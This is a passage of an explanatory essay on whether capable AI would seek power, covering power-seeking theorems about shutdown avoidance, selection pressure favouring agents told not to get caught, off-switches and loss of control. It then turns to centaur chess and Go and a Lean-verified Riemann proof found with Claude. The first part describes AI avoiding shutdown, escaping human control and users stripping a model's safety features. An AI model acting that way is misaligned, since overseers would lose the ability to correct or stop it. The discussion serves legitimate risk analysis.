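Domingos and LeCun both argue that even very capable machines would have no urge to dominate. LeCun's reason is that machines did not evolve as social animals. The main objection is that a machine might seek power without any such urge, as a means to another goal. A chess program's only objective is to win, but it still protects its queen because it wins more often with one.

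The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 generalised this idea to instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists the usual candidates: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, gaining resources and information, becoming more capable, and keeping options open. Bostrom paired the idea of instrumental goals with his orthogonality thesis, the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, so its intelligence would not guarantee that it cares about human welfare.

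The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an extreme case in which a machine given the task of proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. It would do this to get more computing power for the proof, even though nobody had given it a hostile goal.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A small example shows most of the reasoning. An agent faces two doors and can't come back through either. The left door leads to one final outcome, shutdown. The right door lets the agent choose among three: it can spend the rest of its existence composing music, sorting a library or growing tomatoes.

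We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we draw a value between 0 and 1 at random for each of the four outcomes. The agent always chooses the outcome with the highest value. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, and three of the four are reached by going right, so the agent goes right three times in four.

The result doesn't depend on the range from 0 to 1. Any four different values, say 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in only 6 of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, considers a slightly richer environment with one shutdown state and three other places to settle. It proves that, for any initial assignment of rewards, avoiding shutdown is best in at least three-quarters of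 the ways of shuffling them.

The proportion rises with the number of alternatives. With 99 outcomes behind the right door, the agent would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100. In the video game Pac-Man, where death ends the game and survival leaves thousands of possibilities open, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die at once. (A reward function is a rule that assigns a value to every situation.)

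Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, how well an agent can do from there on average across many possible goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

(1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now and *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E takes the average over the possible reward functions. The factor in front cancels the effect of adding up rewards for ever. For shutdown, the formula gives the average of one random draw, which is 1/2. For a room behind the right door, from which the agent can step straight to any of the three outcomes and stay there, it gives the average of the best of three draws, which is 3/4.

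The agent in this calculation has no survival instinct. It avoids shutdown because the outcome it values most usually requires it to keep running. So machines could avoid shutdown even though they did not evolve through a struggle for survival, and the paper lists LeCun among the researchers whose doubts it addresses.

### What the two doors leave out

Neither door in the example carries a penalty, but seizing power usually does. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 by going right, perhaps because people will resist. If the values are drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that it still prefers the right door falls from 75 to 65 per cent. With a penalty of 0.25, it is about equally likely to prefer either door. A preference for open options is therefore much weaker evidence about grabs for power that carry a penalty or risk than about avoiding shutdown when there is no penalty.

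A more serious difficulty is that training does not draw goals at random. If we draw our email filter's two weights at random between −1 and 1, only one pair in eight sorts both training messages correctly. Training searches for such a pair, and it found one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. Their proofs cover perfectly optimal behaviour in finite environments, and they only conjecture that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

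In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) illustrates the point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Someone with those two values swapped is possible, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If we add blackmailing and murdering her to his options, most ways of reassigning his values among the options favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one.

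Defenders can answer that training settles only some of a system's values. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramár, who considered only goals consistent with a system's training. They argued that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is a better use of the counting argument, because training that never involved shutdown might tell us little about how the system will value it. But the paper also notes that Turner himself has since argued that reward is not what trained systems optimise. It says that nobody yet knows whether today's most capable systems represent shutdown as a cost. Experiments are a better way to test this than counting possible goals.

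Thorstad calls another of his objections Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If ten of these states are behind the left door in our example, the best of the thirteen outcomes is there about 77 per cent of the time, so the agent usually chooses that door.

If the theorem predicts behaviour, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. A defender of the theorem could reply that an agent would see all ten dreams as much the same and value them alike. That seems right, but it means that the number of outcomes matters less than what the agent cares about. Most of the goals that people give to machines concern the outside world, and an agent can't pursue those while it is switched off or dreaming. That is a good reason to expect some resistance to shutdown, but it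 depends on what the goals are.

### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad also separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore seek power, and that many agents will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. He has no doubt that money would help him achieve his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The second species argument depends on the third claim, and most of the evidence supports only the first.

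A misaligned system, meaning one whose goals are not the ones people would want it to have, is not necessarily dangerous. A machine that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. The danger comes from a machine that places so little value on human control that almost any gain outweighs losing it.

Russell imagines a system that gives everyone tumours because this is the quickest way to test cancer treatments. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused, saying its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. This is decent evidence that current models interpret instructions less literally than Russell's machine does, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do. A system can describe the right action in conversation and take a different one when it has tools and a deadline.

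Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea of default power-seeking. He defines power as the range of gambles over outcomes that an agent can bring about. He proves that if one position offers every gamble that another does and at least one more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose it. Surviving roughly fits this pattern, since a working agent can always do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it.

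Real choices are rarely this simple, because each option usually rules out something that another allows. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of randomly drawn agents in every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets an agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest (values of 0, 1, 1 and 1) expects a value of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that cares about only one outcome (values of 1, 0, 0 and 0) expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. We need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which option it would choose.

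The exception is an agent that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find this attractive whatever they wanted, unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to pursue it. Tarsney concludes that the claim has some truth but is of little use for predicting how agents will behave in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals. The argument from instrumental goals is therefore strongest if one system gets far ahead of everyone else.

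Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2024. By Tarsney's account, Gallow accepts that some things are useful for nearly any goal but denies that power is one of them. He also warns that if we define power as the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, and the claim that it is useful is no longer interesting. According to Thorstad, Gallow also says in the same work that disempowering humans might close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with. But an agent could presumably keep people around to deal with and still take away their power to interfere.

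### Competition without a plan

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that machines could gain power through competition even if no designer wants that and no machine plans it. Natural selection can occur outside biology, wherever the members of a population vary, each generation resembles the last to some degree, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems already meet these conditions, since companies build many different ones, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever sells.

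Suppose some companies tell their agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The agents with the looser rule can do everything the stricter ones can and sometimes more, so Hendrycks expects them to earn more and spread. Even if only one agent in a hundred follows the looser rule at first, and businesses make just 10 per cent more copies of that kind than of the other in each round, they outnumber the rest after 49 rounds. Software companies release new versions every few months, whereas a biological species might need thousands of years for the same change.

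Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning only that their behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense. The lancet liver fluke, for example, is a parasite with no intentions, yet it makes an ant climb a blade of grass where a grazing animal will eat it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same work, describes an AI that helps researchers build a more capable model that humans find harder to interpret. Such an AI reduces human control, whether or not it aims to.

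Hendrycks's argument answers the objection that machines did not evolve through a struggle to survive, because he thinks that struggle is beginning now. It also gives a reason to distrust Domingos's remark that learning discards the solutions that fail. Markets discard failures too, but a product fails in a market when people stop buying it, and people sometimes keep buying products that harm them.

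On the other hand, people do much of the selecting. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer was slow and insecure, users left it, and Microsoft eventually built a new browser on the same foundation as Google's Chrome. Selection gave people better browsers in that case, but he also gives a worse one, in which rival companies copied TikTok's addictive short videos because they held people's attention. Whether selection helps or harms people depends on what buyers can observe and what the law punishes. If fines and lost customers make the looser agents spread 10 per cent more slowly than the stricter ones, the looser agents' share of the total will shrink.

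Hendrycks accepts that regulation and international cooperation could weaken these pressures, and he recommends both. His argument seems strongest as a warning about what happens if nobody acts. It also depends less than the two doors do on guesses about what machines will want, since one careless company can introduce a variation and its competitors can copy it.

### Conflict without conquest

Even if machines have goals that conflict with ours, they might not fight us. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander near their young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists think the wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys, while the monkeys gain some protection from other predators. People could probably wipe out many kinds of jellyfish, but mostly they swim elsewhere to avoid them. Greater ability makes it easier to conquer a rival, but also to trade with it or find what you need elsewhere.

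Power does not have to come at anyone's expense either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each give way if any of the others asked for a different topping, so each of them has complete power over the order. But once they want different things and refuse to give way, one person can have the power to decide only if the others lack the power to prevent it.

Trade and avoidance are common in nature, but they protect the weaker side only under certain conditions. Bees benefit from people partly because they pollinate crops, and it is not obvious what people could offer machines that did every kind of work better and more cheaply. Avoidance works only where the stronger side doesn't need the same space. Farmers who clear a rainforest destroy the frogs' habitat, usually without any hostility to the frogs. Animals that humans wiped out through indifference are a better guide to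 this danger than those they set out to kill, and gorillas also suffer mostly from indifference.

### Power stations and off switches

Machines also depend on people, who maintain the grids that power them and operate the factories that make their chips. A machine that got rid of humanity would therefore soon stop working. Samuel Butler thought the machines he imagined would treat people kindly for this reason.

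Hendrycks replies that the dependence need not last, since machines could eventually do the maintenance themselves. Butterick thinks a dominating machine wouldn't bother, because people are plentiful and easy to manipulate online. He expects it to use them for physical work and keep them content with "goodies". The objection is a good one against sudden extermination in the near future, but it is much weaker against loss of control, because machines could depend on people without giving them any say, as a farmer depends on his cows.

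Turing suggested in 1951 that people could switch off a machine that behaved badly. In a 2015 talk, Bostrom said that chimpanzees had reasons to switch off humanity but hadn't, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. He said a superintelligent machine would be better at that. Thousands of people may also have copies of a dangerous system, in which case no single company or government could turn them all off. AI Frontiers notes that after Meta released its Llama 2 model openly, users removed the safety features for about $200 in server fees.

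AI Impacts raises a simpler doubt in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. People already own software that is far better than they are at many things, and owning it doesn't generally disempower them. This is true of most software, but most software doesn't manage its owner's affairs. The same page quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no good way to tell an honest manager from one who merely interviews well. If people can't judge an AI either, an off switch is little help because they can't tell when to use it.

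Aguirre is as worried as anyone here, but he denies that people are bound to fail. He wants governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI, and to make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He thinks this is enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. People could still build what he calls tool AI, which might be extremely good at medicine or engineering without combining all three properties. The second species argument depends on the machines being agents with goals of their own, and under his plan people would choose not to build that kind. Companies and governments would have to give up systems that they expect to bring them a great deal of money and military advantage, and Aguirre himself describes them as racing to build such systems.

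## Chess and Go: what happened to the human partner

Chess and Go provide the longest record of what happens to people after a program overtakes them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. For some years after Deep Blue's win, a person working with a chess program could still beat a program playing alone. That advantage has since become hard to detect.

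### How AlphaZero learned from the rules

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them by features that human experts had chosen, so its knowledge of chess was no use for any other game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described DeepMind's AlphaZero. The program started with only the rules and random moves, and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself.

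AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability *p*. It also gives the position a value *v*, its forecast of the result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search then tries out many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves it has rarely tried. The share of attention each move ends up with, π, decides what AlphaZero plays. When the game ends with result *z*, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

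(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term measures the error in the forecast. The second is smallest when the network's first impression of each move matches what the search concluded.

Suppose the network rates a position as even (*v* = 0) and gives a knight move a probability of 0.1. The search gives the same move 0.6, and AlphaZero goes on to win. Training then moves *v* up towards 1 and the network's probability for the knight move up towards 0.6. The next search starts from better estimates, so it produces better results, and the network then trains on those results.

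AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, though DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. The fully trained version won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and a version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

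According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that game-playing software could be both general and strong. It was a general learner because one algorithm, with almost the same settings, learned chess, shogi and Go. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network couldn't play Go. All three games also have exact rules, no hidden information and an undisputed result, which makes them much easier to learn by practice than most human work.

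### When two amateurs beat the grandmasters

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov wondered what would happen if people and computers played as partners. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the first attempt, his 1998 match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With a computer to help each player, they drew 3–3, because Topalov's computer cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

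In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Strong players with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs running three computers won the tournament, ahead of grandmasters with better machines. Kasparov attributed their win to a better process for using the computers, which made up for their weaker chess.

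People could help because chess programs, or engines, had different blind spots. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014), the director of a later tournament, listed things a human could still do, such as deciding which lines to analyze for longer, comparing engines whose results differed, and choosing between moves that an engine rated as equal.

One of Nickel's examples shows how much this could matter. Erdogan Günes had to choose between a rook move and a queen check, and several engines rated both as draws. He trusted them and played the rook move, which led to an equal endgame. The check would have won, thanks to a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared about ten moves later. In tests after the game, the engine Houdini needed 80 minutes to show even a tiny advantage for the check, while Komodo rated it the better move after about seven. Günes could have won by giving the right engine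 more time, but he had to know which engine to trust.

### When the human stopped adding strength

The advantage of human and computer teams over computers alone may have been modest even in 2005, though people still quote that year's result as if it described today's engines. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a newer engine to evaluate moves from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and from computers playing alone in the same years. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the newer engine's choice of move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers' errors. Error size is probably the better measure, because one bad move can lose a game however often a team agrees with an engine.

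The 2014 tournament gives a more direct comparison. After 18 of its 29 rounds, teams led engines playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. If each decisive game had been a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in ten. The teams also had White, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came in those games. A privately built engine on powerful hardware scored evenly against the teams over 30 games. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reported that Anson Williams and his helpers won the tournament, so good teams could still finish ahead of the engines, but probably not by much.

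When AlphaZero appeared, Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over Skynet Goes Live* (2017) concluded that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to a human-computer team, which chess players call a centaur. A contributor to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* replied in 2018 that a centaur with deeply researched openings was still the strongest player in the world, and that AlphaZero would struggle to win a single game against one. Both claims went beyond the evidence from DeepMind's matches, because AlphaZero had played only other programs.

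Correspondence chess, in which players have far longer for each move and may use engines, offers better evidence. Jon Edwards, who won its 32nd world championship, described how the game changed in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a new twelfth move he had prepared before the game. Engines overlooked it because, on a shallow search, it seemed to lose a piece. A few years later he won the world title with only two wins, one of them from a clerical error. He attributes the scarcity of wins to the new neural-network engines, which leave a hard-working human much less to discover.

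Wins have since become even rarer. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws at around 98 per cent in many correspondence tournaments, and organisers are trying out a scoring system that separates better draws from worse ones. According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026), 54 per cent of the games in the current world final had finished by August 2026, all as draws.

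Both sides in these games have a human and an engine, so the draws don't prove that the human adds nothing. Chess is also probably a draw with perfect play, so someone might understand a position better than the engine and still have no way to win. But if human judgement still mattered much, the better players should sometimes beat the worse ones. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a program can now even decide which engine to trust, a decision Günes got wrong.

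The claim that teams of people and computers beat computers alone was true in 2005 and probably still true in 2014, but it has had little support since new engines arrived around 2020. In chess, people kept an advantage in long-term planning only until the engines learned to plan, whereas Domingos expected people and machines to keep different strengths.

### What happened to the players

The shock was greater for Go players because computers had taken much longer to master their game. AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee was move 37 of the second game, which the program estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The following year Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a stronger version. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

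No human Go player has had an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025). By the usual formula, even a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

Yet people have become better at Go. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on both games, describes a study in which Choi and colleagues measured the quality of individual moves. Quality changed little until early 2017, when a free engine of the new kind came out. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by about two in under two years, with younger players improving the most. The timing alone doesn't show that the engine was responsible, but Shin and colleagues compared Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to it, with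 peers who did. Only the players with access improved significantly.

In 2023, Shin and colleagues asked whether players were only copying the new engines. They measured how good players' decisions were and how far they departed from earlier human play. Both quality and novelty rose after the engines arrived, with a marked increase in new openings in games from 2018 to 2021. More novel play also tended to go with better decisions. This fits the idea that the engines helped players find new strategies, though the link is only a correlation.

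Novelty of this kind doesn't necessarily mean independence, since a player who copies an engine's new opening departs from human tradition but agrees with the machine. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* discusses an analysis of 300 years of human games that measured how often an engine would have chosen the same move. Agreement rose steeply after 2017.

Chess engines also made expert training cheaper, which helped talented children but may have hurt trainers. Kasparov points out that a child with a computer no longer needs a professional trainer from an early age, which helped countries with few coaches produce prodigies. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 in 1958, and nobody did so at a younger age until 1991. Players then broke the record twenty times by 2010.

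The predicted loss of interest didn't happen. Lee's defeat brought Go to wider attention, and the new programs have been a boon to the game, according to the study of Go openings. There is much less evidence about income. Defector's *Gukesh D Unleashed The Zugzwang To Become The Youngest World Chess Champion* reported that Gukesh D won $1.35 million when he became champion at 18, but a champion's prize is a poor guide to what an ordinary professional earns. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that many chess professionals were moving to poker because it paid better, though engines may have had little to do with that.

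### Human and AI teams outside chess

Experiments on other tasks show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

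The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Two tasks from one set of experiments make the difference clear:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

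Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. The people reading hotel reviews did little better than guessing, so they presumably overruled the AI at the wrong times.

Teams also did worse at choosing between fixed options, where they fell short by 0.27, than at creating something such as a text or an image, where they gained 0.19. That gain rested on only 34 results and could be due to chance. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments gave each partner separate parts of the job in advance, which is closer to how a sensible manager would divide the work. The analysis also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where a team might be most useful.

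Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and argued that most had given people little chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 trials, with no feedback on which answers were right. When people got both feedback and explanations from the AI, teams beat the better of the two partners working alone by about 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. The first estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no gain, and none of the studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the contrast.

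This is a reason to doubt that the average loss is inevitable, but feedback probably can't keep people useful indefinitely. In three studies with detailed enough data, participants learned to follow a better AI, provided they had informative signals. Following a better AI can bring a team up to the AI's level, but the team can exceed that level only if the person knows something the AI doesn't. Correspondence players learn the result of every game and may spend years studying their engines, yet they now struggle to find anything to add.

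### Why stronger engines gained no power

In both games, people set the goal and the program chose the moves. Anyone could check the final score, even if no grandmaster could explain a particular move. People could also easily stop the machine. By Kasparov's account, IBM shut down the Deep Blue project soon after it got the publicity it wanted.

Protecting the queen is an instrumental goal for AlphaZero, but it can only make legal moves, and no legal move in chess acquires money or computing power. The games therefore show that a machine can become far better than people at a demanding skill without gaining any power over them. The games are much less reassuring about an agent that can send email and spend money.

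Human players also had an advantage that few other workers share: audiences wanted to watch people. In November 2018, the chess world followed Magnus Carlsen's title match in London while stronger engines played one another online, as The New Atlantis described. Organisers can ban engines from human tournaments, and websites run software to catch cheats. A patient waiting for a scan result has no such preference for a more error-prone human, and if tools outpace mathematicians, people may care more about having the theorem than about watching a human prove it.

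Correspondence chess is a better comparison for those jobs because players may use engines. People still take part, and entries for the preliminary rounds of its world championship rose by about 23 per cent in 2026. But they play as a hobby or for a title, and an employer would need some other reason to keep paying a person when an engine could do the work alone.

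## The Riemann Hypothesis: a proof found with a general learner

In Minsky's thought experiment, a machine trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis turns the planet into computing equipment. Bostrom used a similar scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which, according to Understanding AI, an AI agent converts the whole solar system into "computronium", or matter rearranged for computing. The problem suits the story because it is pure mathematics, so the goal is clearly not hostile, and because every attempt to prove it since 1859 had failed.

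On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, an AI given the same problem turns the solar system into computing hardware, but nothing like that happened here. The proof is a good test of Domingos's claim that learning machines will speed up human progress, and a much weaker test of his claim that they won't come to dominate humanity.

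### What Riemann proposed

A quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8 per cent of those up to a million are. In 1896, mathematicians proved a formula for roughly how many primes lie below any number *x*. A precise version, li(*x*), predicts about 78,628 primes below a million. The true count is 78,498, an error of about 130. Mathematicians wanted to know how large this error could get.

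Bernhard Riemann had linked the error to what is now called the zeta function. For *s* greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Multiplying together 1/(1 − 1/*p*ˢ) for every prime *p* gives the same value, so facts about the function are also facts about primes. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and so correspond to points on a plane. He then asked which inputs make the function zero. The inputs −2, −4, −6 and so on do, for simple reasons. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line.

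Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, and the height of the wave grows roughly as *x* raised to the zero's real part. Near a trillion, the wave from a zero with real part 0.75 would be about a thousand times higher than the wave from a similar zero on the line. If every zero is on the line, the error in the estimated count stays below √*x* ln *x* / (8π) for every *x* above 2,657. At a million, that limit is about 550.

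Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed by computer that trillions of zeros lie on the line, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. But there are infinitely many zeros, and a single exception would make the hypothesis false.

### From a failed attempt to a proof

Few people expected a proof soon. About five weeks before one was found, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested "maybe 2050", according to the blogger Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In the final week, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof in 2035. Claude estimated a 0.05 per cent chance of a proof within 40 days.

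In August, an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a different, unintended result about primes. The resulting paper lists Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

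On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this weaker claim, the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur, but need not lie on the line. Alpöge's timeline runs from that announcement to a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. The generalised version extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of related functions, and so covers, for example, the primes that end in 7.

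### What Alpöge chose and what Claude supplied

Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov showed that an equation has few solutions by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. For example, a polynomial of degree 600 has at most 600 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 60 solutions.

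Stepanov needed derivatives to build such a polynomial, because a polynomial's zero is repeated when its derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody could copy his argument directly.

In the four-page note he posted with the proof, Alpöge wrote that he came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas that already worked in a toy setting, and that he guided the work to the right comparable situation. The ideas led the pair to theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. A long chain of these lifts could serve the same purpose as Stepanov's repeated zeros. Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for a million numbers.

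Alpöge counted tens of such surprises and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense", Hindustan Times reported.

So Alpöge set the goal and chose the first approach, while Claude chose many of the later steps. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, Alpöge had told CNN Türk that his dream was to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

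The evidence for this division of labour is the word of one participant, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic floated on the stock market the day before he released the proof, though he has denied that this explains the timing. Anyone can check the proof without trusting him, but outsiders can't check his account of who thought of what in the same way.

The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Others call such partnerships "centaur science", after the teams of humans and computers that play chess together. The chess record is a reason for caution, because a human partner's contribution can shrink quickly as the machine improves. To measure what Alpöge added, someone would have to give the same version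 of Claude the same six weeks with a less gifted mathematician, or with none. The August attempt, with less expert guidance, failed, but the model may also have been weaker.

### How strangers checked 17 million lines in a day

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish.

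Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they do. The check is the same whether the answer came from a mathematician or a language model.

Lean applies the same idea to whole proofs. The author states a theorem precisely and supplies steps that lead to it from basic axioms. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if one fails. MIT lecture notes classify everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, as "untrusted search". If Claude writes a false step that sounds convincing, the kernel will still reject it.

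Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the day after the release. Its signatories had applied four criteria:

1. **The statement is correct.** Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained the Riemann Hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof file.
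3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the hypothesis in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming the usual theory of sets is sound.

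The third criterion guards against worthless proofs that Lean would accept. For example, an author could define "zero" so that the function has none, which would make it trivially true that all its zeros lie on the line. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reported that people had recently found mismatched statements or non-standard assumptions in some of the proofs OpenAI had released in Lean.

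Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks on Alpöge's code and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. The result would now be wrong only if there were an unnoticed fault in several separately written programs or in Mathlib's well-studied definitions.

The joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis, although Alpöge also claims the generalised one. It does not identify which ideas in the proof are new or which of the 17 million lines matter. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge wrote that "the Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

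His note had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers around the world repeated the figure. On 23 November he apologised and explained that the figure was a joke. Some readers took the apology to mean the proof was in trouble, but he replied that he had no doubts about it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*. He expects other mathematicians to simplify the argument greatly.

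Domingos's two conclusions are in tension because people who check everything a machine does can't work much faster than they can check. This problem is mostly avoidable in mathematics, because one program can check another's work. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated is the one they intended, but that takes much less work than reading the proof.

Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow too. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude took about eleven days in August to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s.

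### True, but for unknown reasons

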